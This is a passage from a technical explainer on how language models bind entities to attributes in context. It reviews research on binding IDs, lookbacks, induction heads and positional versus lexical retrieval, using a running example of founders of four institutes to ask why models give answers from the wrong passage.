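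Feng and colleagues moved the markers of two pairs to their midpoint, so that the model would do no better than chance at matching them, and then looked for the directions that restored the right pairing. Fifty of Tulu-2-13b's 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap bindings, while random sets of dimensions failed. In a text with three entities, the team's measure of similarity didn't clearly separate the second marker from the third, even though swaps in the same 50 dimensions showed that the model did distinguish them.

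### Could a shared template bring markers together?

The intervention in LLaMA-13b forced the markers together. To explain ordinary wrong-passage answers in similar passages, one would need a longer argument:

1. The model finds an attribute by matching markers.
2. It mixes up pairs whose markers are close.
3. Passages with the same template get closer markers than passages with different wording.
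4. In an ordinary run, the markers come close enough to cause errors.

For very short texts, the swaps support the claim about matching, and the LLaMA-13b experiment supports the claim about mixing up close markers. The claim about templates is the weakest, because none of these studies compared the distance between markers in passages that share a template with the distance in passages that don't.

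The closest evidence comes from *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026), which used texts that give each person several attributes, such as where they were born and where they live now. The team asked for the answer by analogy ("given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?"), because a more direct question would have let induction heads find it by matching words. In the middle layers of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations at the attributes roughly formed a grid. One direction followed the order of the people, and the other followed the order of the relations, such as "born in" and "living in". When the team moved an attribute's activations across this grid, the model favoured that attribute most when the activations were in the cell for the person and relation in the question.

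Markers for relations with similar meanings also ended up close together on the grid. For example, if Bob "hates" being a guard and "dislikes" being a student, the activations at "guard" and "student" are similar. However, this comparison was between attributes of one person, not between the same attribute of different people.

Still, the grid suggests that the risk of mixing up the founders would come from the shared relation rather than the repeated wording. All four institute passages state the same relation, so the four founders would differ only along the direction for entities. If the Dell passage named the institute's architect instead, Moreau would differ from Okafor along both directions. But changing "was founded by" to "was established by" might not help much, because the meaning is nearly the same.

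There is also evidence against the claim about templates. The two sentences in the capitals task share a template, and LLaMA-30b still answered almost perfectly. In another of Feng and Steinhardt's tests, the two sentences also shared a value (Carol from Italy likes arts, and Samuel from Italy likes swimming), and accuracy was 100%. So at least with two pairs, a shared template doesn't bring the markers close enough to cause errors. The transfer results also support this, because markers from sentences about food would be unlikely to work in sentences about capitals if they depended heavily on wording.

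Gur-Arieh and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of a template. They wrote 12 phrasings for each of two tasks and chose one at random for every group, so that one object "is stored in" a box and another "ended up in" one. The models retrieved the answers in the same way as before. However, the team measured how the models retrieved answers, not the distance between markers or the number of errors. The new phrasings also kept the same relation, so the grid account gave little reason to expect the markers to move apart.

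If the markers mainly record order, the number of passages may matter more than their wording. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained a probe to tell from the activations which group in a list an entity came from. The first and last groups were easy to identify, but those in the middle overlapped, and the overlap grew as the lists went from 5 to 20 groups. A Farrow passage in the middle of 20 others would then be at risk of being mixed up even if every passage used different words. The wrong answer should also tend to come from a neighbouring passage, so in the four-passage example "Moreau" and "Petrov" would be more likely than "Lind".

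*Legible Failures* (2026) indirectly tested whether close markers cause errors in ordinary runs by training probes on models' activations and checking them on questions that the models got wrong. Across 14 models, the probes still found the right answer about 32% of the time, compared with a baseline of 12.5%, so the activations still contained information about the right binding in some of these errors. In the rest, the markers may have merged, or the probe may have failed to read them.

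## Lookbacks and how they differ from induction

According to the binding account, the model stores markers such as "third institute" and "third founder" beside the names. It must then get from a question about the Farrow Institute to the word "Okafor". *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* traces a route of this kind through the layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024. The researchers used short stories about characters' beliefs. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model then has to answer what Carla believes the cup contains. Apart from the beliefs, this task is much like finding the founder of one institute among several.

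### One reference in two places

A lookback starts from a reference, which identifies something in the text without spelling it out. In these stories the references are ordering IDs. The model copies the reference to two places. One copy, the address, is stored beside the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position where the model will need that information, such as the end of the question.

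An attention head then joins the two. It forms its query from the pointer $p$ and its key from the address $a$, so the score for that position depends on

$$(W_Q\,p)^{\top}(W_K\,a)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's learned query and key matrices. The two copies don't have to be identical, as long as this product is high when they come from the same reference. The head then attends to the position with the matching address and brings back the payload.

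This arrangement suits a model that processes the passages before the question. The model doesn't yet have the question when it processes the founders' names, but it can store every founder with an address and later fetch only the relevant one.

On the four institute passages, the model would use two lookbacks in a row:

1. While reading the passages, it gives "Farrow" the ordering ID for the third institute and "Okafor" the one for the third founder.
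2. It copies Farrow's ordering ID to the position of "Okafor". That position now holds the address "third institute", the ordering ID "third founder" and the name itself.
3. When "Farrow" comes up again in the unfinished sentence, the model retrieves its ordering ID from the passage and passes it on to the final "by". This is the pointer.
4. In the binding lookback, a head at "by" matches the pointer to the address at "Okafor". The payload it brings back is the ordering ID "third founder", not the name.
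5. In the answer lookback, "third founder" serves as a new pointer. It matches the same ordering ID at "Okafor", and this time the payload is the name.

In the stories, each address combines the ordering IDs of a character and an object, because the question mentions both. For the institutes, one ordering ID is enough.

To retrieve Farrow's ordering ID, the model still has to do an ordinary match between two occurrences of a name. The researchers' pseudocode does this by looking up the character in the question among the characters in the story. If the passages also described a Farlow Institute, the model could retrieve the wrong ordering ID at this step, and it would then answer with the wrong founder even if both lookbacks worked correctly.

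### A third answer

In a lookback, the model retrieves information from "Okafor" twice, once for an ordering ID and once for the name. The main experiment tested whether the final position holds a reference before it holds a word. The researchers used 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model answered correctly. In the first story of a pair, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second. In the second story, Carla's tea comes first and Bob's water second. Both prompts ask what is in Carla's cup, so the right answers are "coffee" and "tea".

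The researchers took the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt, the colon after "Answer", and patched it into the first run, one layer at a time. The result depends on what the patched vector contains:

- If it holds only the names from the question, the answer should stay "coffee", because the question hasn't changed.
- If it holds the answer word, the answer should become "tea".
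- If it holds a pointer to the first drink, the answer should become "beer", which is the first drink in the story the model is now working from.

Patching at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", which neither run gives on its own. Since that word doesn't occur in the second story, the patched vector must have carried something like "first drink", which later layers looked up in the first story. After layer 56, patching produced "tea" in all 80 cases, so the model had already retrieved the word by then. The answer lookback therefore seems to take place between layers 52 and 56.

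The same test would work on the institutes. Suppose a second prompt puts the Farrow passage second and gives its founder as Sato. If the model works as it does on the stories, patching the final "by" in the middle layers should make it answer "Moreau", the second founder in the original prompt. That answer would come from the wrong passage even though the prompt is unchanged. Patching in the late layers should give "Sato".

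A literal text match can't easily explain the "beer" result. The first story still says that Carla filled the cup with coffee, and the question still asks about Carla and the cup, so matching those words should lead to "coffee".

"First drink" could mean the first in order or the one at a particular token position, since the two sentences in each story have the same form. Dai and colleagues put filler phrases in front of their lists to shift every token without changing the order, and their results suggest that order matters rather than token position.

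### How the two copies get there

In another experiment, the researchers located the addresses by reversing the two sentences of a story without changing any names or drinks. They then replaced the activations at "beer" with those at "beer" in the reversed story, and did the same for "coffee". Each drink kept its identity but took on the other's place in the order. When they did this at layers 33 to 38, the model usually answered "beer" to the question about Carla's cup. This is much like Feng and Steinhardt's marker swap, except that the markers came directly from a run of the model instead of from an average difference.

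The researchers also checked whether the address and the pointer come from the same source. They patched the characters and objects in the story, giving "Carla" and "cup" the ordering IDs for first place and "Bob" and "bottle" those for second. When the model could then update its activations at the drinks, the addresses and the pointer changed together and still matched, so the answer generally stayed the same. But when they held the activations at the drinks fixed, the addresses kept the old ordering IDs while the pointer took the new one, and the model answered "beer". This effect appeared at layers 20 to 34.

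These results are strong evidence that the model copies one reference to two places. They also suggest how binding errors could arise. If the pointer and the address do not match, the model can retrieve a real answer from the wrong passage, even though every name is stored correctly. Whether this happens in ordinary runs is unknown, because the researchers analysed only stories that the model got right.

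They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and in Qwen it also appeared with stories about three characters. On BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct held the pointer at layers 33 to 51 and the answer from layer 59. But the pointer's directions in the activations were quite different from those in the researchers' own stories, so a direction measured on one kind of text might fail on another.

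The team chose these three models because they did well on the task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 35% of the simpler questions correctly, and the team didn't examine its internals. Its errors could come from failed lookbacks, or it might not use lookbacks at all.

### The 2024 entity-tracking circuit

Some of the same researchers had already found something like the answer lookback in an older model. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-7B lists of objects in seven boxes and had it complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The original dataset described the boxes in the same words, as in "Box F contains the apple", so a model could answer by finding the longest matching text and copying the next word. To prevent this, they reordered the descriptions, as in "the apple is in Box F".

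They identified 72 attention heads that were enough for the task. With all other heads replaced by their average outputs, the model was still right 66% of the time, the same as the full model. Some of the 72 heads passed the position of the right object to the end of the prompt. Other heads there, which the team called value fetchers, used that position to find the object and copy its name.

The patching test again relied on a third answer. Suppose the model reads a list of a document, a pot and a cross, and the question is about the document's box. The researchers patched in the position heads' outputs from a run on a different list, where the right answer was the third object, a computer. If the heads carry a position, the model should now answer "cross", the third object in its own list, and this is largely what happened.

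The roles of individual heads are less certain. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had two automated systems built on Claude Opus 4.1 re-examine the circuit. Both systems found several value fetchers that didn't consistently behave as the original paper described. This casts doubt on those heads' labels, but less on the use of position, which was established by patching whole groups of heads.

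### Is a lookback just a longer induction?

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* calls lookbacks fundamentally different from induction heads because in induction the model passes information about a token only to the next token, while in a lookback it also copies that information to the place where the answer will be needed.

In the two-head induction circuit, the token "Okafor" receives a record that "by" came before it, but the final "by" needs no such copy because it is already that word. No information has to move from the passage to the question until the induction head copies the answer.

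But a circuit that matches only one token can't distinguish between four passages with the same template. A head that matched all of "Farrow Institute was founded by" would need information about "Farrow" in two places, at "Okafor" and at the final "by". A lookback has the same arrangement, so the information at "Okafor" could be called an address, the information at "by" a pointer, and the name "Okafor" a payload.

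A literal match and a lookback still differ in where the two pieces come from. In a literal match, one comes from "Farrow" in the passage and the other from "Farrow" in the question. In a lookback, both come from the passage, because nothing in the question shows that Farrow was third. The experiment with the fixed drinks supports this for the stories, because the pointer changed when the researchers changed the ordering IDs in the story, even though the question stayed the same.

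In both lookbacks and induction, an attention head matches a query to a key and copies a value. They differ in what the query and the key encode, and therefore in where the query has to get its content. The table shows this for the institutes. Its last row is about a different question, which institute came after Farrow.

| Kind of retrieval | What the key encodes | What the query encodes | What the head copies |
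|---|---|---|---|
| One-token induction | "by" came before | "by" | Okafor |
| Longer literal match | "Farrow Institute was founded by" came before | "Farrow Institute was founded by" | Okafor |
| Binding lookback | Third institute | Third institute | Third founder |
| Answer lookback | Third founder | Third founder | Okafor |
| Induction over entities | Farrow was the previous institute | Farrow | Hale |

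*Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that the usual test for induction heads doesn't show which mechanism a head uses. A head that helps with lookbacks on ordinary text could therefore still pass the test.

### Induction over whole entities

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found a mechanism that works like induction but matches entities instead of neighbouring words. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and trained probes to read each character's main trait from the activations. As the model read about one character, the probes could recover that character's trait and usually also the previous character's. The model stored the two traits in nearly unrelated directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot.

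To find out what the prior-entity slot does, they used shorter lists with one short sentence for each of six characters, such as "Alice is tall." In their example, the order was Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and Elaine, and the model had to name the character after Alice. They thought that Bob's sentence holds a record that Alice came before, so a head that matches on that record would find Bob. An induction head does the same with the previous token, but here the previous item is a character several words back.

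They tested this with a second list in which Alice and Carol had traded places, so David came after Alice. They then patched the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from this list into the original. Those sentences were worded identically in both lists, but the model's answer shifted from Bob towards David. Patching the keys had a larger effect than patching the values, as one would expect if the record helps a head decide where to attend.

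The model didn't use this record to retrieve attributes. In another test, it had to name the tall character, and the second list swapped Alice's and Carol's traits. Patching Alice's and Carol's own sentences changed the answer, but patching the sentences after them had no effect, even though probes can read the previous character's trait there.

This makes one possible cause of wrong-passage answers less likely. At "Okafor", the prior-entity slot may contain information about the Dell Institute. If the model used that slot to answer questions about founders, it could answer a question about Dell with "Okafor". Qwen3-32B doesn't seem to use the slot for these questions, at least on these short lists. This mix-up would also produce an answer from the next passage, so it couldn't explain why a question about Farrow produces "Moreau".

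*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes another mixture of induction and lookup, for patterns such as "lamp, river, river". On this account, early heads turn the words into variables, giving A-B-B. Other heads then apply induction to the variables, rather than to the words themselves, to predict the next one. Finally, retrieval heads look up the word that belongs to that variable, which closely resembles an answer lookback. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports three heads in another model that turn words into variables in the same way. Their outputs encoded the abstract variable rather than the particular word.

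### Two bindings on one token

In most of these experiments, each attribute belongs to one entity. Bogdan and Lindsey also tested sentences in which an attribute belongs to two, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Here Alice prepares the food and Bob consumes it. The model had to complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares" without a chance to reason first.

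Across 400 prompts, Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and much larger open models often failed too. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest frontier models at the time, succeeded most consistently. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store one fact at each name. The difficulty therefore seems to come from storing two bindings on one token.

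Scores of up to 75% don't show that a model has both bindings. As the researchers note, it could store one binding for each object and guess the other. It could also score this high by literal copying. "Alice consumes drinks" appears word for word in the text, so a model could copy the answers about who consumes what and guess the rest.

Researchers don't know how the successful models do it. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the models may store two combined facts on "food", keep the facts in separate slots, or store one fact on the full stop after that word. Nearly all the evidence about binding IDs and lookbacks comes from open models, so frontier models may bind in ways that these studies haven't found.

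### What the head matches on

A single attention head can match on more than one property. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, using lists of nine objects in boxes and questions such as "Which box is the jam in?" In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, they picked out nine heads that attended to the right box often enough to study. They isolated each property's contribution to the match by comparing keys that matched the query on that property with keys that didn't, while keeping other factors the same.

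They did this for the place of each pair in the list and for the name of the object. A head's score for box $i$, before the scores become attention weights, then splits into three parts:

$$\ell_i = \ell_i^{\text{order}} + \ell_i^{\text{name}} + \ell_i^{\text{rest}}$$

Swapping either the order part or the name part of two boxes' keys moved some of the attention from the right box to the other one. Swapping both parts moved most of it, and swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. In one example, the order part gave some support to one wrong box and the name part gave some to another. Such errors are easy to miss in the final attention weights.

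The order part is clearly an abstract marker, but the name part is harder to classify. Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat retrieval by name as one of the ways models look up bound entities. But "jam" could also be stored at the box's label just because it came a few words earlier, and "Farrow" could be stored at "Okafor" for the same reason. In that case, a head that uses the name is matching on surface text. If the name is instead stored there because the text says Okafor founded Farrow, it serves as a marker, as in the direct binding that Feng and Steinhardt found. A sentence like "Unlike the Farrow Institute, the Dell Institute was founded by Moreau" could distinguish the two cases, because "Farrow" would be stored at "Moreau" only if a nearby mention is enough.

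The working criterion for telling copying from binding confusion is therefore whether the model matches on surface text or on an abstract marker of the entity, such as "third institute". A surface match depends on the words near the answer, so rewording a passage can change it even if the facts stay the same. Swapping the markers changes a marker match, even with the wording left intact.

When a head uses both wording and markers, the error comes from whichever gave the wrong name its lead. Suppose again that a head gives Moreau, the wrong name, a score of 3.1 and Okafor 3.0. If the wording contributes 2.0 to each and the markers contribute 1.1 to Moreau and 1.0 to Okafor, the markers caused the error. But if the markers contribute 1.5 to Moreau and 1.7 to Okafor, while the wording contributes 1.6 and 1.3, then the model had the right binding and the wording outweighed it.

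## Three ways to find a bound entity: by position, by name and by direct pointer

If one attention head can match on both the place of a passage and the name of its entity, a model may have several routes to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues identified three. They differ in what information reaches the end of the prompt just before the model looks up the answer. For the unfinished sentence about the Farrow Institute, they would work like this:

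- In positional retrieval, the final "by" holds something like "third passage", and the model fetches the founder from the third passage. This is the lookback with ordering IDs.
- In lexical retrieval, the final "by" holds "Farrow", and the model fetches the founder whose activations also carry "Farrow".
- In reflexive retrieval, the final "by" holds a pointer to "Okafor" itself, and the model follows it to that word.

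Earlier studies found that models retrieve bound entities mainly by position, although position predicted the answers less well in lists of seven than in lists of two or three.

### When the answer comes before the entity asked about

The reflexive route is useful when the answer comes before the name in the question, even though a model that can point to the answer seems to have found it already. For example, the answer to "Which institute did Okafor found?" is "Farrow", which comes before "Okafor" in the passage. The activations at a token can only hold information about that token and earlier ones, so those at "Farrow" cannot record that Okafor founded it. A head that searched for an institute marked "Okafor" would therefore find none.

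The model can get around this in four steps:

1. At "Farrow", it creates a pointer that identifies that very word.
2. When it reaches "Okafor", it copies the pointer there.
3. When "Okafor" comes up again in the question, the model fetches the pointer from the passage and passes it to the end of the prompt.
4. An attention head follows the pointer back to "Farrow" and copies the name.

In step 3, the model might fetch the word "Farrow" itself rather than a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the end of one prompt with activations from another prompt whose answer, such as "cod", didn't occur in the first. If the activations already held the word, Gemma-2-2B should have answered "cod". It didn't, presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to. When they patched one layer later, the model did answer with the missing word, so it had completed the lookup by that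 layer.

They also tested whether the model has to retrieve information from the passage when it processes the question. When they blocked attention from the entity in the question to its earlier occurrence and the token after it, accuracy fell to 6%.

### The middle of a long list

The main experiments used lists of up to 20 groups, such as an object and its box, or a musician, a style and an instrument. The researchers patched the end of the prompt so that each route would lead to a different answer, and counted which answer the model gave. They ran nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on two tasks, and two of them on all ten tasks.

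With 20 groups, the positional signal determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and lexical and reflexive retrieval explained many of the others. Some answers matched none of the three routes, but these clustered around the group that the positional signal pointed to and became rarer with distance. The signal therefore still indicated position in the middle, but only approximately. The other eight models showed the same pattern.

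Besides the positional route, the models relied more on the reflexive route when the answer came first in its group, more on the lexical route when it came last, and on both when it came in the middle. All four institute passages put the founder last, so the answer to a question about a founder should depend mostly on the passage's position and the institute's name.

A list with more groups is also longer, so either the number of groups or the length could blur the positional signal. The researchers padded shorter lists with filler until they were as long as the 20-group list. Padding changed the results little, which suggests that the number of groups matters more than the length.

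### Adding the three signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the routes into a formula that gives each group $i$ in the list a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to, and each $w$ is the weight of a signal. The term $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve centred on $i_P$ with spread $\sigma$, so the positional signal also adds to the scores of nearby groups. Each $\mathbf{1}$ equals one for the group its signal points to and zero for all others, so the lexical and reflexive signals each add to the score of only one group. The spread depends on the place in the list, and the lexical and reflexive weights can too. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials turns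 the scores into probabilities.

The researchers fitted the formula to patched runs of Gemma-2-2B on the music task, covering all 8,000 combinations of the three positions in a list of 20. They compared its probabilities with the model's on held-out combinations, using a similarity measure that ranges from 0 for distributions with no overlap to 1 for identical ones. The formula averaged 0.95, while a rule that always chose the group at $i_P$ averaged 0.44.

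That gap makes position look less useful than it is. The rule put all the probability on one group, so it did badly whenever the model divided its probability among several. Even giving every group the same probability scored 0.50. When the researchers kept the bell curve and dropped the other two terms, the score was between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer came in its group. Much of the improvement therefore came from spreading the probability around a position instead of putting it all on one group.

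Suppose now that there are 20 passages and the target is the tenth. Let the positional weight be 20 and the spread 2, and leave out the reflexive term. These numbers, and the lexical weights below, are invented for illustration. The bell curve then contributes

$$20 \times \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 3.99$$

to the target's score, 3.52 to each of its neighbours and 2.42 to each passage two places away. In an ordinary prompt the lexical signal points to the target as well, so the lexical weight adds to the target's score alone. The table gives the probabilities, rounded to the nearest percent, for three lexical weights.

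| Lexical weight | Right answer | Two neighbours together | Other 17 passages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 6% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| 0 | 32% | 41% | 27% |

The right answer is still the most likely single answer in every row, because both signals point to it. A model that always gave the highest-scoring answer would make no mistakes here. But the researchers fitted the formula to averages over many runs, and in a single run the positional signal could be off-centre. A small shift wouldn't matter with a lexical weight of 3, but it could produce the wrong founder with a weight of 0.5, because the target then leads each neighbour by less than 1.

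### Where the wrong answers should fall

The formula shows how strongly wrong-passage answers should cluster next to the target if this kind of binding confusion causes them. In the example, the target's two neighbours account for about 60% of the probability of a wrong answer, compared with 11% if all 19 distractors were equally likely. The lexical weight affects only the target's score, so a weaker lexical signal should produce more errors without changing how they are distributed among the distractors.

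The errors should also be most common in the middle of the list, where the spread is widest. If the spread were 0.5, as it might be near the start, the same positional weight would add about 16 to the target and only 2.2 to a neighbour, so position alone would be enough to identify the target.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in lexical signals for names that didn't occur in the prompt, so Gemma-2-2B had nothing in the prompt to match them to. The model fell back on position, and its answers scattered around the place the positional signal pointed to. In another experiment, they made the two signals point to the same group, and the model consistently gave the answer from that group.

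The other experiment suggests how the lexical signal could weaken without any intervention on it. Filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" separated the groups but gave the model nothing new to track. In Gemma-2-2B, the mixture of routes hardly changed at first, even when the text became ten times as long. With more filler, lexical retrieval declined and the model relied slightly more on position, although position also became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. Long documents with a few similar facts far apart could therefore be riskier than a compact list of the same facts.

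*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on where errors fall. The models received a list of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects, and then had to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The list used different wording ("the peach is in Box 1"), again to prevent simple induction.

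Probes of CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B found no running record of all the boxes. The models seemed to gather the contents of the relevant box only at the end of the prompt, much as they do when retrieving from a list that doesn't change. When an object was added to a box, the models also used some of the same attention heads as for the original list, and sent information about position along much the same directions in the activations.

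One experiment used prompts with a single added object and erased the signal at that object which showed that it was now in the box. In about 80% of the resulting errors, CodeLlama-13B named an object one place away from the target. In about another 10%, it listed objects in the order of the text, usually from the beginning. The rest had no clear pattern. This fits the prediction, although in such a short list some errors would land next to the target by chance.

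Tang and colleagues also describe errors that occurred without an intervention. After an instruction to remove an object, CodeLlama-13B sometimes named the correct remaining objects but then added some from adjacent boxes. They don't report how often. They also found that a removal affected objects in nearby boxes more than those farther away, and that this difference was smaller when the question was about a box in the middle. When the prompt included two solved examples, the difference mostly disappeared in CodeLlama-13B but not in Gemma-2-9B, so how strongly errors cluster may depend on the prompt and the model.

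Some of the binding errors in this study did not involve neighbours. The researchers told models to remove a hat from Box 0 when the hat was in Box 3, and then asked what was in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly treated the hat as gone 84% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 49% of the time. The models seem to mark the object as removed without tying the mark to a particular box. Erasing the mark restored the hat to the answer in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's. A similar mistake could suppress the right name in a set of passages and lead the model to answer with a wrong one from anywhere in the list.

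Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, found evidence against clustering. Across seven models, an item's place in the list helped to predict whether the answer would be wrong, but the wrong answers came from neighbouring places no more often than chance. The models also did best on early items and didn't improve again towards the end of the list, although the three-route account predicts that they would. This might be because the researchers put 256 tokens of unrelated text between the list and the question. That text also makes their results hard to compare with those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who usually asked the question straight after the list. Clustering therefore has better support from interventions than from errors that models make on their own.

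### Models that rely more on names

The balance between the routes depends partly on how a model represents position. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching experiments on 22 models with lists of 20 groups. Thirteen of the models used RoPE in every layer. RoPE is a standard method that lets an attention head take into account how far apart two tokens are. The other nine, including the newer Gemma-3 and Gemma-4 models, changed the method between layers or left it out of some.

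Position explained more answers than either of the other routes in all 13 standard models, but the lexical or reflexive route explained the most in all nine hybrids. Of the answers that one of the three routes could explain, position accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B but only 22% in Gemma-4 2B. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained only on text mainly used position, while one also trained on images mainly matched on content.

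The 22 models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models with the same number of parameters and the same training settings. One used RoPE in every layer. Another used RoPE only in layers where each token could attend to a short stretch of text, and used no positional encoding in layers where tokens could attend to the whole text. A probe could read an item's place in the list from the activations with 95% accuracy in the first model but only 83% in the second. In both models, a probe could read the name bound to that item with about 99% accuracy. The second model also relied less on position and more on the lexical route.

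Relying on names brings a different risk, because a model can confuse similar names. Enouen and Galhotra hid four numbers in a long text, each labelled with a four-word key, and asked for the number that went with one key. When the keys had no words in common, the standard model was right 97% of the time and the hybrid 88%. When the keys shared two of their four words, accuracy fell to 85% for the standard model and 57% for the hybrid.

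In versions of the models trained on longer texts, 82% to 94% of the hybrid's errors were numbers that belonged to another key, so they were wrong-passage answers. The standard model made fewer errors overall, but a similar proportion of them, 76% to 94%, were of this kind. The hybrid's reliance on names could explain why it made more errors, but the researchers didn't test this by patching the models during these errors. They also didn't report whether the wrong keys were next to the right one.

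A model could therefore mix up the bindings of neighbouring passages if its positional signal is imprecise, or of similar names if its lexical signal is imprecise.

### Retrieval by name or a long match

The lexical route makes binding harder to distinguish from copying, because an induction head that could match back as far as the institute's name would do almost the same thing.

Unlike an ordering ID, the lexical signal can come straight from the question, as it would in a literal match. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this on questions whose answer came after the entity asked about. When they blocked the entity in the question from attending to any entity in the list, at every layer, accuracy was still 90%, compared with 6% in the blocking test on reversed questions.

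Lexical retrieval still worked when the phrasing was varied at random, which is evidence against an induction head that has to match all of "Farrow Institute was founded by". But a head could still match on "Farrow" alone, which might be stored at "Okafor" only because the two words are close together. The filler experiment doesn't rule this out either, because it put filler between the groups and never between an entity and its attribute.

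Errors between similar names, such as Farrow and Farlow, are therefore weak evidence for either explanation, because approximate induction and a blurred lexical signal would both produce them.

Errors from neighbouring passages are more informative, especially when the wrong answer comes before the target. If earlier heads carried "Farrow" too far forward, it could end up at "Petrov" in the next passage, and a head matching on that name might then copy the wrong founder. "Farrow" could not end up at "Moreau", which comes before it, but a blurred positional signal could favour either neighbour. Tang and colleagues counted errors on both sides together, so their 80% doesn't show how many came from before the target.

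## When the model holds the right binding but gives the wrong name

A model with a blurred positional signal fetches the wrong founder. But a model could also fetch the right one and still output "Moreau". An answer that depends on bindings can therefore go wrong at three points:

- Storage: the model records the bindings too indistinctly to tell Okafor's from Moreau's, for instance because their markers are too close together.
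- Lookup: the bindings are distinct, but the model follows the wrong one, for instance because a diffuse positional signal points to the neighbouring passage.
- Output: the model fetches "Okafor", but something else gives "Moreau" a higher score.

An output failure is compatible with induction copying. Induction heads that match on the shared wording can add more to Moreau's logit than the heads that follow the binding add to Okafor's, just as wording can outweigh the right binding within a single head. So evidence that a model had the right binding when it answered wrongly would count against binding confusion but not against copying.

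### Right answers inside wrong runs

*Legible Failures* is the broadest search for such evidence. Each prompt listed eight pairs, with a noun and an action word joined by a colon. The list was followed by 64 random tokens and a request for the action paired with one of the nouns. All the pairs shared one template, and the researchers matched nouns with actions at random, so the model couldn't rely on knowledge from training. They trained a probe to identify the right action from the residual stream at the last token, then tested it on new prompts.

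Two of the 16 models made too few errors to analyse. On the other 14 models' errors, the probes' success rate averaged 32%, which was 19.6 percentage points above the one-in-eight baseline (95% interval: 10.1 to 29.6 points). The rate ranged from 8% in Pythia-410M to 65% in OPT-1.3B. Some of the errors weren't wrong-passage answers, because the researchers counted the highest-scoring of 25 actions as the model's answer, and only eight of those actions were in the prompt.

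To check whether the probes were only picking up which actions were in the prompt, or which came last, the researchers kept the list of pairs unchanged and asked about each noun in turn. A probe that read only the list would make the same prediction every time and be right once in eight. The probes' predictions changed with the question, and their accuracy averaged 0.371 above the baseline. Only Pythia-410M's probe failed to beat it. This control included questions that the models answered correctly, so it shows that the probes generally read something specific to the question, but not that they did so on any particular error.

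The researchers then tried to repair the errors, using prompts with six pairs and a longer stretch of filler. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, the researchers added a vector to the residual stream at the last token, pointing from the average activations for the model's answer towards those for the probe's answer. The remaining layers then ran as usual. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Pythia-1.4B went from 32% to 75%, while Qwen2.5-14B, which was already at 89%, gained less than a percentage point. The method repaired 10% to 67% of errors, depending on the model, compared with 2% to 18% for random vectors of the same length. But it also turned 3% to 36% of correct answers into wrong ones.

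Even when the researchers supplied the right action themselves and steered the model towards it, they repaired only 18% of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's errors. In a replication that used the same settings for every model, the same steering repaired 13% to 38% of the errors in four small models outside the Pythia family. Changing the activations at that point evidently had limited effect on these models' answers, so the failed repairs are weak evidence about whether the models had the right binding.

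A successful repair doesn't prove that the model had the right binding either. The added vector pushes the model towards a particular word, which could work even if the model had never linked that word to the noun. In a follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, two of the same researchers, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), steered copies of Pythia-1.4B saved at different points in its training. In an early copy, steering repaired 239 of 298 errors when the researchers supplied the right answer as the target, but only 56 when the probe chose the target. Most of the repairs with the supplied answer therefore depended on information that the probe hadn't found in the model.

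### A value in the prompt that the model fails to report

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) call it a "procedural hallucination" when a model fails to report a value that the prompt clearly determines. In one of their tasks, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and later KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each. It ends with a request for KEY1, followed by "KEY1 = [".

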